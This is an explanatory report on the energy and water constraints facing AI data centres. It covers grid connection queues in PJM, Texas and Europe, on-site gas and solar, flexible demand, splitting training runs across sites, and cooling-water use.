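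Longer-term forecasts are much worse. PJM executives have warned of a shortfall of up to 60 GW over the next decade without unprecedented action to support new power stations, according to Bloomberg's *PJM Sees Major Power Shortfall Over Next Decade Amid Data Center Boom* (2026). A study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator projected that, in the worst case, some customers would lose power on more than 13 days a year around 2030, according to DiGangi's *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (2026). That is over 100 times what PJM's planning standard allows.

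These outcomes are possible only if data centres keep connecting faster than firm power grows. If utilities behave as Gramlich describes, they will make new data centres wait rather than let the grid become that unreliable. PJM is also preparing rules to let large new users connect early if they can cut their demand when the grid needs it. The worst-case study is therefore probably a better guide to how long data centres will have to wait than to how many blackouts there will be.

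### Growth of 19% and growth of 2%

Since 2000, power to US data centres has grown by an average of 19% a year, while the capacity of the US grid has grown by 2%. In November, Arshad (2026) reported this comparison by the insurance broker Howden in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*. The data-centre figure covers one group of customers that started out very small, while the grid figure covers the system that serves everyone.

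The problem has so far been smaller than the two growth rates suggest, because data centres took up only about 5% of US grid capacity in 2025. At 19% growth, they need about another 1% of the grid's capacity each year, while the grid adds 2%. Data centres would be taking roughly half of the new capacity, leaving the rest for other users.

If data centres and the grid kept growing at these rates, data centres would take up more than 10% of the grid's capacity by about 2030, and their growth alone would then use all the capacity that the grid adds each year. Homes, factories and electric cars could then use more power only if the grid grew faster or data centres grew more slowly.

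The 2% average overstates the grid's recent growth because it includes the gas boom of the early 2000s. The CSIS figures imply that total capacity has grown by only about 1% a year since 2010. Firm capacity has hardly grown at all. The 19% average, by contrast, is a little below the 22% growth that Smith and colleagues estimate for US data centres' electricity use in 2025.

### Requests that never become data centres

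In October 2025, requests to connect data centres in Texas totalled 143.5 GW, while the state's highest recorded demand was 85.9 GW. In Britain, proposed data centres total about 50 GW, while national demand peaks at about 45 GW. If all of them opened and ran at full power, Britain's peak demand would more than double.

Not all the proposed data centres will open, so adding up requests for grid connections doesn't produce a forecast. Some developers apply before they have a customer, hoping to find one once they can offer a site with power. Others apply in several places for a single project and plan to build wherever they can connect first. As an illustration, if every British developer applied in three places and built in one, 50 GW of proposals would turn into less than 17 GW of data centres.

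A developer who expects to wait five years for a grid connection has good reason to apply early and submit several requests, which makes the queue longer for everyone. Grid operators have responded by asking for larger deposits and proof that the developer has land. Works in Progress argues that they should also auction places in a fast queue, because developers know better than officials which of their projects are likely to succeed.

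Past requests to connect power stations give some idea of how many data centre requests are real. Power station developers have withdrawn 72% of the connection requests they have made since 2000. If data centres in Texas dropped out at the same rate, about 40 GW would remain, nearly half of the state's record demand. The consultancy Ascend Analytics expects more than 80% of the new large loads seeking a connection in Texas to lack matching generation by 2030 (Wilden, 2026, *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*). That figure is less alarming if most of those projects would never have needed the power.

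In PJM, the same problem affects what everyone pays. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's electricity customers, compared utilities' requests for large users with the previous forecast. The projected increase in demand for 2028 had risen from about 19 GW to 32 GW in one year. PJM executives warned that such forecasts had become irrational, according to Energy Connects' *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom*.

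In January 2026, PJM cut its forecast of peak summer demand in 2028 by 4,414 megawatts, partly because it had checked the requests more carefully, POWER Magazine reported. PJM now wants firm commitments, such as contracts, before it includes a project in its forecast for the next few years. Utilities also have to ask large customers whether they have applied elsewhere.

The July shortfall may largely be the result of demand forecasts that were too high. PJM planned a special purchase of about 6,800 megawatts to fill it. *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that utilities then lowered their forecasts for large users again, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies calculated that PJM might need to buy as little as 630 megawatts. PJM will recalculate the shortfall before starting the purchase, which it now hopes to do in March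 2027.

The market monitor and state consumer advocates want PJM to postpone the regular auction due in December 2026 until it removes data centres from the forecast. They argue that customers could otherwise pay billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

Short-term forecasts have been much more accurate. PJM expected large new users, mostly data centres, to draw about 7.7 GW at the July 2025 peak. They drew at least 8.2 GW, not counting areas that didn't report. A forecast made a few months ahead covers buildings that are nearly finished, while a forecast for 2030 includes many that are only planned.

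### Europe and China

European developers face queues similar to those in America. Ember, an energy think tank, reported in 2025 that data centres in Europe's main hubs (Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin) typically waited seven to ten years for a connection. In both regions, private companies propose most new power stations and data centres, and grid companies then have to find the capacity to connect them. Developers who don't need to be near customers can build elsewhere. CSIS notes that Louisiana and Mississippi, which previously had no sizeable data centres, have attracted projects of several gigawatts.

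China has built much faster. By its official figures, it added about 430 GW of generating capacity in 2024, two and a half times what the United States had added since 2010. Most of it was solar and wind, which are less dependable at peak hours. By PJM's ratings, the additions still come to roughly 100 GW of firm capacity in one year, while American firm capacity stayed flat.

State-owned companies run China's grid and build long-distance lines ahead of demand. The government also steers new data centres towards inland provinces with spare power. A Chinese developer is therefore much less likely than an American one to finish a data centre and find that it can't connect to the grid.

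China has the power for its data centres but struggles to fill them. Its main shortage is chips, because American export controls restrict its access to the most advanced ones. The United States has the chips but struggles to connect them to the grid. If the controls loosened or Chinese chipmakers caught up, a slow American grid could shift some AI development abroad, and advanced AI would then be delayed less worldwide than in the United States.

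### How much has the grid delayed so far?

CSIS says that the largest technology companies can't get enough electricity for the chips they already own, but it doesn't estimate how many chips are idle. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh predicts that 50 to 60% of US data centre projects will miss the one-to-two-year schedules their developers hope for. This is one person's forecast, and a project can miss such a short schedule without being very late.

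Growth in data centres' total electricity use shows little sign of slowing. Smith and colleagues estimate that in the US it has sped up every year since 2024. In PJM, where waits are among the longest, large users drew more power in summer 2025 than PJM had forecast. Growth might have been even faster with a better grid, but shortages of chips and memory were also holding it back.

Delays at individual sites reduce total compute by less than the capacity delayed. A company that can't connect to the grid in Virginia may put the same chips in Texas, or run them on its own generators as xAI did in Memphis. The company loses some time and money, but most of the computing still happens.

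PJM's revised forecasts give a rough idea of the delays to come. According to Utility Dive, Jefferies interpreted the January cut as a sign of late projects rather than weak demand. PJM (2025) found support for up to about 30 GW of data centre growth between 2025 and 2030, or 6 GW a year. At that pace, the 4.4 GW cut from the 2028 forecast equals about nine months of growth, and the later cut of about 6 GW from the planned purchase roughly another year. The true delay is probably well below the combined 21 months, because some of the reduction came from removing duplicate requests and from changes to the forecasts for electric cars and the economy.

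## Can AI companies get power without waiting for the grid?

Slow grid connections hold AI back only if companies have no other way to get power. In December 2025, Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman and colleagues at Epoch AI argued in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Ostrovsky's guide gives the reasoning. Electricity costs little compared with the chips that use it, so a company that can afford the chips can also pay a lot for power. It can buy its own gas turbines or solar panels, split its computing between sites, or use the grid only when there is power to spare. American power generation barely grew for decades, but neither did demand, so the record doesn't show how fast the country could add power if customers wanted more.

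### The price of a gigawatt

Epoch AI models the yearly cost of a typical US data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment. The total is about $8.5 billion, with the price of servers and buildings spread over the years they last. The electricity it uses in a year is:

*1 GW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours ≈ 7.1 TWh*

The 1.14 accounts for cooling and other overheads, and the 0.71 is the average utilisation. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $590 million a year, or 7% of the total. Doubling the price of power would therefore raise the total yearly cost from $8.5 billion to $9.1 billion. Such a price increase might close an aluminium smelter, but it would hardly change an AI company's plans.

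The yearly cost and electricity's share of it depend on how long the chips last. If the company replaced them after three years, the yearly cost would be about $13 billion and electricity would make up less than 5% of it. If the chips lasted seven years, the cost would fall to $7 billion and electricity's share would rise to a little over 8%.

Waiting for power costs far more than paying a high price for it. If a finished data centre full of chips had no electricity for six months, its owner would still pay almost $4 billion, enough to cover a doubled power price for more than six years. A company that expected the delay would buy the chips later and lose less, but it would fall behind its competitors.

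This shows that AI companies will pay almost anything for power, but suppliers may still be unable to deliver it. If every turbine factory is full, a higher bid takes a turbine from another buyer without adding to this year's supply. CSIS therefore organises its analysis around "speed-to-power", meaning how fast a site can get electricity for its chips.

### Gas turbines on site

Most companies that build their own power plants choose natural gas. They favour turbines derived from aircraft engines, or large piston engines, because these start quickly and come in small units that a company can add one at a time. Some plan to run on gas only until they are connected to the grid, then keep the plant as a backup.

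xAI has shown how fast this can go. It brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days, according to Ostrovsky. Its Memphis site, with more than 400 megawatts of turbines, was still the largest data centre to have used on-site generation as its main source of electricity when the IEA reported in April 2026. xAI cut back the turbines after it got a 150-megawatt grid connection and batteries of the same size.

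The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and University of Tennessee researchers found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods after xAI installed them. In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice that it would sue xAI under the Clean Air Act for running turbines without permits. The county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines the next month. By then xAI had already trained Grok 4 at the site, so the dispute came too late to delay that model, but companies that do the same elsewhere can expect earlier opposition.

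A company that leaves the grid also needs spare generating capacity to keep its power reliable. Data centres typically aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes a year without it. A gas turbine is available only 85% to 95% of the time because of breakdowns and maintenance. The IEA calculates that a 1 GW data centre therefore needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines.

Ten 100-megawatt turbines could supply one gigawatt, but if each is available 95% of the time, all ten are available together only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). With 13 turbines, the site would fall short of one gigawatt for about 27 hours a year. With 15, this falls to roughly half an hour. These figures assume that turbines fail independently. If they all depend on one gas pipeline and it fails, spare turbines wouldn't help, so the site also needs stored fuel or diesel generators.

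The spare turbines make the electricity expensive. If the turbines are at the low end of the reliability range, the IEA estimates that the electricity costs $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour, while large industrial users in Texas and Louisiana pay as little as $60 for grid power. Epoch AI's model assumes about $83. Using the IEA's figures instead would raise the data centre's yearly cost by 8% to 11%, an increase AI companies can afford.

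Getting the turbines is harder. US buyers ordered about 54 GW in 2025, just over 40% of the market, so world orders came to roughly 130 GW. The leading manufacturers can make 50 to 60 GW a year. Waits have reached five years or more, and companies have started ordering early to secure a place, which makes the waits longer.

AI companies might be able to get turbines sooner by buying other customers' places in the queue. The IEA could trace only about 10% of the US turbine orders directly to data centres, so most of the turbines are going to utilities and other buyers that might sell their places for a high enough price. But some of those utilities want the turbines to supply data centres through the grid, and outbidding them would only move power from one data centre to another.

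Companies plan to build over 100 GW of gas plants dedicated to data centres, but satellite images suggest that work has not started on most of that capacity. The IEA tracked 63 of these projects, with a combined capacity of 50 GW, and found that site preparation had not begun for 75% of the capacity by February 2026. About 5%, or 2.5 GW, was complete or nearly complete, the same share as a year earlier. Another 11% had visible structures, up from 6%, so more plants should open soon.

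The IEA doubts that on-site gas is faster than waiting for the grid once many companies try it. A developer needs turbines, permits and often a new gas pipeline, and each can take years. xAI moved quickly, but it installed its turbines in 2024, before world orders jumped by 70%, so later developers may have to wait longer. The National Center for Energy Analytics is more optimistic in *The Rise of AI*, which forecasts that gas turbines and engines will meet most new AI power demand over the next two to five years.

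The IEA projects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas plants worldwide by 2030, mostly in the United States. Some of the turbines would be spares, so the plants could supply 9 to 20 GW of data centres. On-site projects would then cover only 6% to 13% of the growth in US data centre capacity.

### Solar power, batteries and nuclear reactors

Solar panels avoid the wait for gas turbines, but a data centre also has to run at night. If panels in a sunny place produce a quarter of their rated power on average, a data centre that drew one gigawatt continuously would need at least four gigawatts of panels. It would also need batteries that could supply a gigawatt for about 15 hours, and another source of power for a cloudy week. Most battery systems run out after a few hours, so solar power works best alongside gas or a grid connection.

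Companies can build solar and batteries quickly. In Texas, peak solar output rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025, Works in Progress reports. Battery capacity there grew from almost nothing to 8.6 GW over about the same period. Cost is more of an obstacle than speed. HEC Paris, a business school, estimates that meeting all the new demand with new power plants would cost about $300 billion with gas and $800 billion with renewables and storage. The price of solar and storage has also risen to 53% above what forecasters expected before 2022.

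Data centres buy renewable energy, mostly from distant solar and wind farms, under contracts that cover almost half of the electricity they use. These contracts help pay for new supply, but the data centres still draw their power from the local grid and have to wait for a connection.

On-site gas plants would struggle to power AI training without batteries. Thousands of chips in a training run start and stop together, and power demand in one block of a data centre rose from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A typical turbine takes about five minutes to reach full output. The IEA expects data centres worldwide to have 20 to 25 GW of their own batteries by 2030, many of which will smooth out sudden changes in demand rather than power a site overnight.

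Nuclear power suits data centres well because it runs day and night, but little new nuclear capacity will come online before 2030. Some companies buy power from existing plants, as Meta did in a 20-year deal with the nuclear operator Constellation. Such a deal may keep an old reactor open, but if the reactor would have kept running anyway, other customers have to get their electricity elsewhere.

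Data centre companies had conditional agreements to buy power from 45 GW of planned small modular reactors at the end of 2025, up from 25 GW a year earlier, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Manufacturers hope to build these reactors largely in factories, and the agency expects the first around 2030. It projects that nuclear plants of all kinds will supply data centres with about 45 TWh more in 2030 than they do now, equivalent to about 5 GW running all year. Part of that increase will come from existing reactors.

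### Other countries and orbit

A company that can't find power in the United States could build abroad. China has the most power to spare. In *AI's Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*, ruima reports an estimate by the investment bank Macquarie that AI in China will need only 1% to 5% as much power by 2030 as the country added in the past five years. Macquarie's estimate for the United States is 50% to 70%.

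The export controls on chips stop American companies from using much Chinese power, and they hold Chinese companies back too. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

Europe also has long queues for grid connections, and on-site gas power there would cost $190 to $300 per megawatt-hour because fuel is expensive. The Gulf states have cheap energy and want AI investment, but attacks on data centres in the region have made building there riskier.

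Google is looking into data centres in space, where a satellite in the right orbit gets sunlight almost all the time and needs no grid connection. But a gigawatt would take about three square kilometres of solar panels, assuming they turn a quarter of the sunlight into electricity. The chips would also need huge radiators, because there is no air or water to carry heat away, and repairs would be difficult. Orbital data centres seem very unlikely to provide even one gigawatt of capacity by 2030.

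### Splitting a training run between sites

Finding 500 megawatts in each of 20 places is easier than finding 10 gigawatts in one. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works out what a 10-gigawatt training run would need if it were spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near a gas plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable would link the sites.

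Every site would hold a copy of the same model. The developer would split each batch of training data between the sites, and each site would calculate how to change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The sites would then combine their results, update their copies and start on the next batch.

Exchanging results between sites would slow training only slightly in Epoch AI's example, a model with 72 trillion parameters that needs about 1.8 million updates. Finishing in 100 days allows about 4.8 seconds per update. Epoch AI allots a quarter of a second of that to the exchange, so training would take only about 5% longer even if the chips sat idle during every exchange.

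Light in a fibre takes 24 milliseconds to cover the whole network, which leaves most of the quarter-second for sending data. The links would have to carry six petabits (six million billion bits) per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Even at that capacity, the network would cost about $410 million, compared with around $150 billion for the racks of chips alone.

Developers have already split smaller training runs between data centres. Nvidia, for example, trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft, Google and others are building linked gigawatt-scale data centres that could share one huge training run, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

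A single campus is still simpler to run. More links between sites mean more possible failures, and a developer would need permits from many states and towns. A future training method might also need much more communication than today's methods do.

Splitting a run lets a developer collect power in smaller amounts, but it adds no power, and the spare capacity may disappear when the grid needs it. The largest gas plant on Epoch AI's list, Rock Springs in Maryland, runs only when demand peaks, so it produces just 2% of what it could in a year. A data centre could use the plant the rest of the time, but during the peaks it would have to cut its own demand or find another source.

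### Using the grid's idle hours

*Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University study, estimates how much new demand the US grid could take if data centres agreed to such cuts. It covers 22 balancing authorities, the organisations that keep supply and demand equal in each part of the grid. Together they serve 95% of the country's peak demand, and their demand over the year averages only 53% of its peak.

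For each authority, the researchers took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 and found the highest summer and winter peaks. They assumed that the grid could supply that much again but no more. Then they added a constant new demand to every hour and calculated how much of it would have to go:

*cut = existing demand + new demand − seasonal peak*

If the result is negative, no cut is needed. Suppose a grid's summer peak is 100 GW and data centres add 10 GW. On an ordinary day when other users need 80 GW, the data centres can run at full power. On a hot evening when other users need 94 GW, the total would be 104 GW, so the data centres must cut their use from 10 GW to 6 GW.

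For each year, the researchers added up these cuts and divided the total by the energy the new users would have consumed if they had run nonstop. They then searched for the amount of new demand that brought the nine-year average of this share to a chosen limit.

| Share of new users' energy cut | New demand the grid could take | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
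| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

A cut of 0.25% equals switching off completely for about 22 hours a year. Most cuts would be partial, so they would be spread over 85 hours. In nearly 90% of those hours, the new users could keep at least half of their power.

This would cost an AI company very little. If a data centre costs $8.5 billion a year, losing 0.25% of its work wastes about $21 million. Losing 5% would waste $425 million, still far less than leaving installed chips idle for six months. The company could pause training and resume it later, send customers' requests to another region, or run the site on batteries for two hours.

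In *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Varun Sivaram writes that roughly 100 GW of data centres could connect in the near term with no new power plants or grid upgrades. He founded and runs Emerald AI, which sells software for adjusting data centres' power use, so he has a commercial interest in flexible demand.

That claim overstates the study's findings. Norris and colleagues didn't account for the limits of transmission lines, which can keep spare power from reaching a particular site, or for how long power plants take to start and how fast they can change their output. They warn against concluding that the country can do without new peaking plants or a larger grid.

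The method may also overstate the headroom in spring and autumn, because it applies the summer peak to April, May, September and October, when owners often shut power plants for maintenance. The data end in 2024, so data centres opened since then have already used some of the headroom.

The main finding probably holds despite these objections, because it depends on the well-established fact that grids have a lot of unused capacity most of the time. The most serious problem is the missing transmission limits, which could reduce the 76 GW considerably, though nobody can say by how much without studying each site.

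It is odd that so few data centres have taken this deal if it is so good. Ostrovsky makes the same point and blames technical difficulty. Sivaram blames habit, since data centres have always promised their customers almost perfect uptime. Regulation is another reason. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* says that markets can pay power stations to produce less when there is too much electricity, but no framework rewards large users for cutting demand when there is too little.

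Flexible data centres could also pollute more. The Nicholas Institute, the Duke centre that published the study, has reported concerns that many would respond to requests to cut their grid use by starting diesel generators. Batteries or cleaner backup generators would avoid this but cost more.

Evidence from working data centres is encouraging but limited. Before the Duke study, Google had already reduced non-urgent computing when grids were under stress in Oregon, Nebraska, Taiwan and elsewhere. In Texas, one cryptocurrency company at times cut its demand by 95%, and in one month it earned more from doing this than from mining Bitcoin. But Bitcoin mining is easier to interrupt than AI services that respond to users, because no customers are waiting for an answer.

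In the closest test for AI, in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2025, Emerald AI's software cut the power use of a cluster of 256 GPUs by 25% for three hours without missing its service-quality targets. That would be enough for many of the cuts in the Duke study. However, 256 GPUs would fit in four of Nvidia's standard racks, and a grid operator would want to see the same result at hundreds of megawatts before relying on it.

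### How much could this add by 2030?

According to the IEA's figures, on-site gas could power 9 to 20 GW of data centres by 2030, and nuclear plants could provide the equivalent of another 5 GW. Epoch AI projects that AI's worldwide power capacity will grow by about 70 GW over the same period, from 30 to 100 GW. Gas and nuclear together would cover between a fifth and a little over a third of that growth, and less if some of the power went to data centres that don't run AI.

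US demand could exceed the level in this projection. Ostrovsky says US AI data centres alone could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if current trends continue. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that American AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028. Most new data centres will therefore still need the grid. Of the ways to avoid the wait for a connection, only flexible demand could add tens of gigawatts by 2030.

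By one estimate, the US would still be about 11 GW short of the power its new data centres need by 2028, even with gas turbines, fuel cells, sites at nuclear plants and converted Bitcoin mines. The estimate is Morgan Stanley's, reported second-hand by an anonymous newsletter in *Can the grid deliver the watts the chips have already ordered?* (Waggs, 2026). Chips that Nvidia has already scheduled imply 67.6 GW of new demand. Data centres under construction and spare grid capacity account for about 30 GW of that, and the other sources would fill most of the gap, leaving about a sixth of the new demand unmet.

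That list of remedies leaves out flexible demand, which could fill an 11 GW gap using about a seventh of the 76 GW of room that Norris and colleagues found. This would work only if the room is where companies want to build and Morgan Stanley hasn't already counted it as spare grid capacity. A turbine ordered today might not arrive until 2031, but a utility and a data centre could agree on a flexible connection well before 2028.

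## Could a shortage of water hold AI back?

Evaporating water often takes less electricity than any other way of cooling a data centre. A one-gigawatt data centre may therefore also need tens of millions of litres of water on a hot day. Water is harder than electricity to transport over long distances, so most sites depend on what the local utility can supply.

### How the heat gets out

*Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes how many data centres remove the heat from their chips. The heat first passes into a loop of water inside the building. A chiller cools that loop by moving the heat into other water, which flows outdoors to a cooling tower. Nozzles at the top of the tower spray the warm water while fans draw air up through it. Some of the water evaporates, which cools the rest, and the cooled water collects at the bottom and goes back inside.

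Removing one kilowatt-hour of heat by evaporation takes about 1.5 litres of water. One large operator reported using 1.55 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing at its evaporatively cooled sites in 2024, according to *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026). Evaporation also leaves minerals behind, so the operator has to drain some of the water and replace it.

Withdrawal is all the water a site takes, and consumption is the part that evaporates or otherwise doesn't return. Data centres typically consume about 75% of the water they withdraw. Homes consume only 5% to 15%, because most of their water goes down the drain to a treatment plant.

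A dry cooler cools without evaporating water. Like a car radiator, it uses fans to blow outside air over pipes of hot liquid. Many newer sites use dry coolers for most of the year and spray water into the incoming air only on the hottest days.

The term "closed loop" often means only that the liquid next to the chips circulates without evaporating. The same building may still have a cooling tower outside that evaporates water. Filling the closed loops takes little water. Masanet estimates about 0.5 to 1.5 million litres for the chilled water of a 100-megawatt site, which is what three to eight American homes use indoors in a year.

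Saving water usually means using more electricity. Evaporation can cool the liquid below the temperature of the outside air, especially if the air is dry, but a dry cooler can't. Han and colleagues compare two data centres run by the same company in Nevada and find that the one that mostly avoids evaporation uses 6% to 10% more electricity over the year for the same computing. Operators say evaporative cooling cuts a site's electricity use by 10% to 35% on hot days. Amazon gave the 35% figure when it announced a water-cooled campus in Louisiana, so it had a reason to choose a high number.

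AI chips may make dry cooling cheaper, because liquid-cooled chips can tolerate warm coolant. Masanet calculates that if the coolant can be as warm as 45°C, a dry cooler is enough until the outside air reaches about 40°C. Few places get that hot for long. But about 20% of the heat in a liquid-cooled AI rack still leaves through air, which has to be cooler than the coolant. Many operators therefore want some water for the hottest days.

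### One gigawatt in litres a day

Take a site whose computing equipment draws one gigawatt all day, or 24 million kilowatt-hours. Its water consumption is:

*water = 24 million kWh × (litres per kWh at the site + overhead × litres per kWh at the power stations)*

Direct use is the water used at the site, and indirect use is the water used at the power stations. The table shows direct use, calculated from Han and colleagues' figures. The town's figure assumes that each home uses 522 litres a day indoors, which is Masanet's average. The farm is an imaginary 1,000 hectares, with a crop that needs six millimetres of water a day for 100 days a year.

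| Million litres a day | Average withdrawal | Average consumption | Withdrawal on the hottest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW with cooling towers | 38 | 29 | 96 |
| 1 GW with dry coolers, plus water on hot days | 5 | 4 | 31 |
| 1 GW with dry coolers only | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Town of 10,000 homes | 5 | 0.5 | 8–13 |
| Irrigated farm of 1,000 hectares | 16 | 16 | 60 |

The site with cooling towers withdraws as much water as seven such towns but consumes as much as 55 of them. Over a year, it consumes less than twice as much as the farm. All these comparisons are correct, and people on each side of the argument can pick the one that supports their view.

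Meta's one-gigawatt site in Lebanon, Indiana, is close to the second row of the table. Meta says the site will use no water for most of the year, but the company has secured 30 million litres a day for the hottest days. EPRI estimates that a 150-megawatt data centre could consume about 1.3 million litres a day, which scales up to about 9 million for a one-gigawatt site. The scaled figure is between the table's figures for cooling towers and for dry coolers that use some water.

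Generating a data centre's electricity often consumes more water than the data centre does itself. At the 2023 average for US data centres of 4.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, power stations would consume about 120 million litres a day to supply the site that uses cooling towers. Switching to dry coolers would save 29 million litres at the site, but generating the extra electricity would evaporate up to 12 million litres elsewhere. Dry cooling would still save water overall, and most of the water still used would not be drinking water.

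### National and global totals

US data centres directly consumed 66 billion litres of water in 2023, up from 21 billion in 2014, according to the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024). The researchers simulated the cooling systems of each type of data centre in its local climate. They also estimated indirect use, the water consumed in generating the data centres' electricity, by working out which power stations supplied each region and how much water those stations consumed. Indirect use was nearly 800 billion litres, 12 times direct use. Boudreau (2026), in *Data centers’ hidden water footprint is linked to the grid*, reports that an analysis by Ceres, a sustainability organisation, also found that indirect use far exceeds direct use.

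The indirect figure depends heavily on how researchers count hydropower. Reservoirs lose water to evaporation, but many also serve irrigation or flood control, and some of that water would have evaporated without a dam. Masanet gives an American example in which hydropower consumes 84 litres per kilowatt-hour if all the evaporation is attributed to electricity. The figure falls to about four after subtracting what would have evaporated anyway and dividing the rest among the reservoir's uses. The lowest national average in Masanet's review, which leaves out hydropower, is 1.11 litres per kilowatt-hour for all electricity. At that rate, the 800 billion litres would fall to about 200 billion.

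*Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers* (Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues, 2025) projects that AI servers alone will use 731 to 1,125 billion litres of water a year in the United States between 2024 and 2030. This appears to be an average over the period, so the 2030 figure would be higher. The study started from forecasts of chip production, placed the servers in states where AI companies already build, and modelled cooling and the local grid. Indirect use, which comes from generating the servers' electricity, made up 71% of the total. The best cooling practices would cut direct use by more than 85%.

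Han and colleagues based their forecast on what companies report. If data centres use as much water per kilowatt-hour in 2030 as they did in 2024, they will directly consume roughly 230 to 420 billion litres that year. If they cut that rate by 10% a year, the total will be about half as large. Masanet shows that any single forecast should be given little weight. By combining published assumptions, he gets anything from 66 billion to 1.5 trillion litres of direct use in 2030. When he adds indirect use, his highest estimate is 24 times his lowest.

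Company reports show that much of this water use is a matter of choice. Across five of the largest operators, direct consumption in the United States in 2024 ranged from 0.10 to 1.36 litres per kilowatt-hour. The heaviest user consumed 23 billion litres, nearly three times as much as the other four together. Companies rarely publish how much water individual sites use on their hottest days, which is the figure that matters most to a water utility. Public data don't fill this gap, because local governments hold much of the information and nobody collects it in one place (Trygve M., 2026, *Analyst Notes*).

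A world total is even less certain. If data centres everywhere used as much water per unit of electricity as American ones did in 2023, the 485 TWh they consumed in 2025 would have required about 180 billion litres directly and 2.2 trillion indirectly. This is a rough estimate because climates, cooling systems and power stations differ so much.

### Why figures per query disagree

Published estimates of the water used per AI query differ by orders of magnitude, mostly because they include different uses of water. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (2023), an early paper from Shaolei Ren's group at the University of California, Riverside, set out a method that includes the water used for cooling, generating electricity and making the hardware. Other estimates include only the water that evaporates at the data centre.

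Estimates of the water used to produce the same short AI answer can differ about 2,000-fold, depending on the site and on what is counted. Suppose the answer takes 0.3 watt-hours of computing. An efficient data centre that consumes 0.1 litres of water per kilowatt-hour would use 0.03 millilitres on site, less than a drop. For a data centre with cooling towers and the average American power supply, the total consumed on site and in generating the electricity is about 1.9 millilitres. Some power stations withdraw 200 litres of river water per kilowatt-hour and return nearly all of it. Counting the water withdrawn at such a station, instead of the water consumed, raises the figure to about 66 millilitres.

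Queries also differ in energy use, so a video or an agent's task may need a thousand times as much water as a short answer. An estimate from 2023 may be out of date, because the energy needed for each task has fallen quickly. None of these figures can show whether a particular town has enough water for a particular data centre.

### Small totals and hot days

Many people in the industry think the water problem is overstated, as Lazar (2026) argues in *Data centers, water myths, and what the numbers really say*, an opinion piece on TechRadar. National totals support this view. Irrigation accounts for about 43% of US water withdrawals, or roughly 400 billion litres a day. Han and colleagues forecast that, without efficiency gains, data centres will directly withdraw 0.8 to 1.6 billion litres a day in 2030, which is 0.2% to 0.4% of the amount withdrawn for irrigation.

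Some comparisons that people use to play down the problem are unfair, though. A hamburger's water footprint includes the rain that fell on the cattle feed, and less than 2% of the footprint comes from public water systems, whereas data centres mostly use treated drinking water. By 2030, data centres could account for about 1% of withdrawals from US public supplies but 4% to 7% of consumption.

A water utility also has to meet demand on its hottest day, when data centres cause the most trouble. On the day they use the most water, most large users need 1.5 to 2.5 times their average, while data centres usually need 3 to 10 times theirs. The ratio is highest at sites that evaporate water only in hot weather, so a design that saves water over the year can still need large pipes and pumps. Microsoft asked for 2.6 million litres a day for a site in Wisconsin that would use an average of 87,000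 litres a day, a ratio of 30.

Few utilities have that much to spare. In the most recent national survey, from 2006, the average system serving between 100,000 and 500,000 people could treat about 15 million litres a day more than its customers needed at peak demand. Systems serving over 500,000 people could spare an average of 36 million. The gigawatt site that uses water only on hot days would need 31 million, and the one with cooling towers would need 96 million. Han and colleagues think that conditions are probably similar or worse now.

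Water can run short because the source is low or because the treatment works and pipes can't supply enough. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) points out that the infrastructure can fail at peak demand even where the river has enough water. New treatment works and pipes take years to build. If the river or reservoir is short, the utility has to find a new source, which can take 20 years or more. Officials in one Virginia county expect to need new sources before they can raise the supply to a planned data centre from 8 to 30 million litres a day.

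Companies also keep building in dry places. Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) reports that two-thirds of new data centre construction since 2022 has been in areas with high water stress. Developers go there for land, tax breaks and cheap energy. Evaporative cooling also works better in dry air, so it often saves the most electricity where water is scarcest. In Arizona, some data centres have consumed over nine litres of water per kilowatt-hour in their peak month, several times the yearly average for cooling towers elsewhere.

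### When drought cuts the power supply

Drought can also affect a data centre's electricity supply, even if the site uses no water itself. Coal and nuclear plants, and many gas plants, make steam to drive turbines and then have to cool it. Many do this by passing river water through the plant once and returning it warmer. If such plants supplied the one-gigawatt site, they could withdraw more than 5 billion litres a day. They would consume only a small part of that, but they can't run at full power without enough river water.

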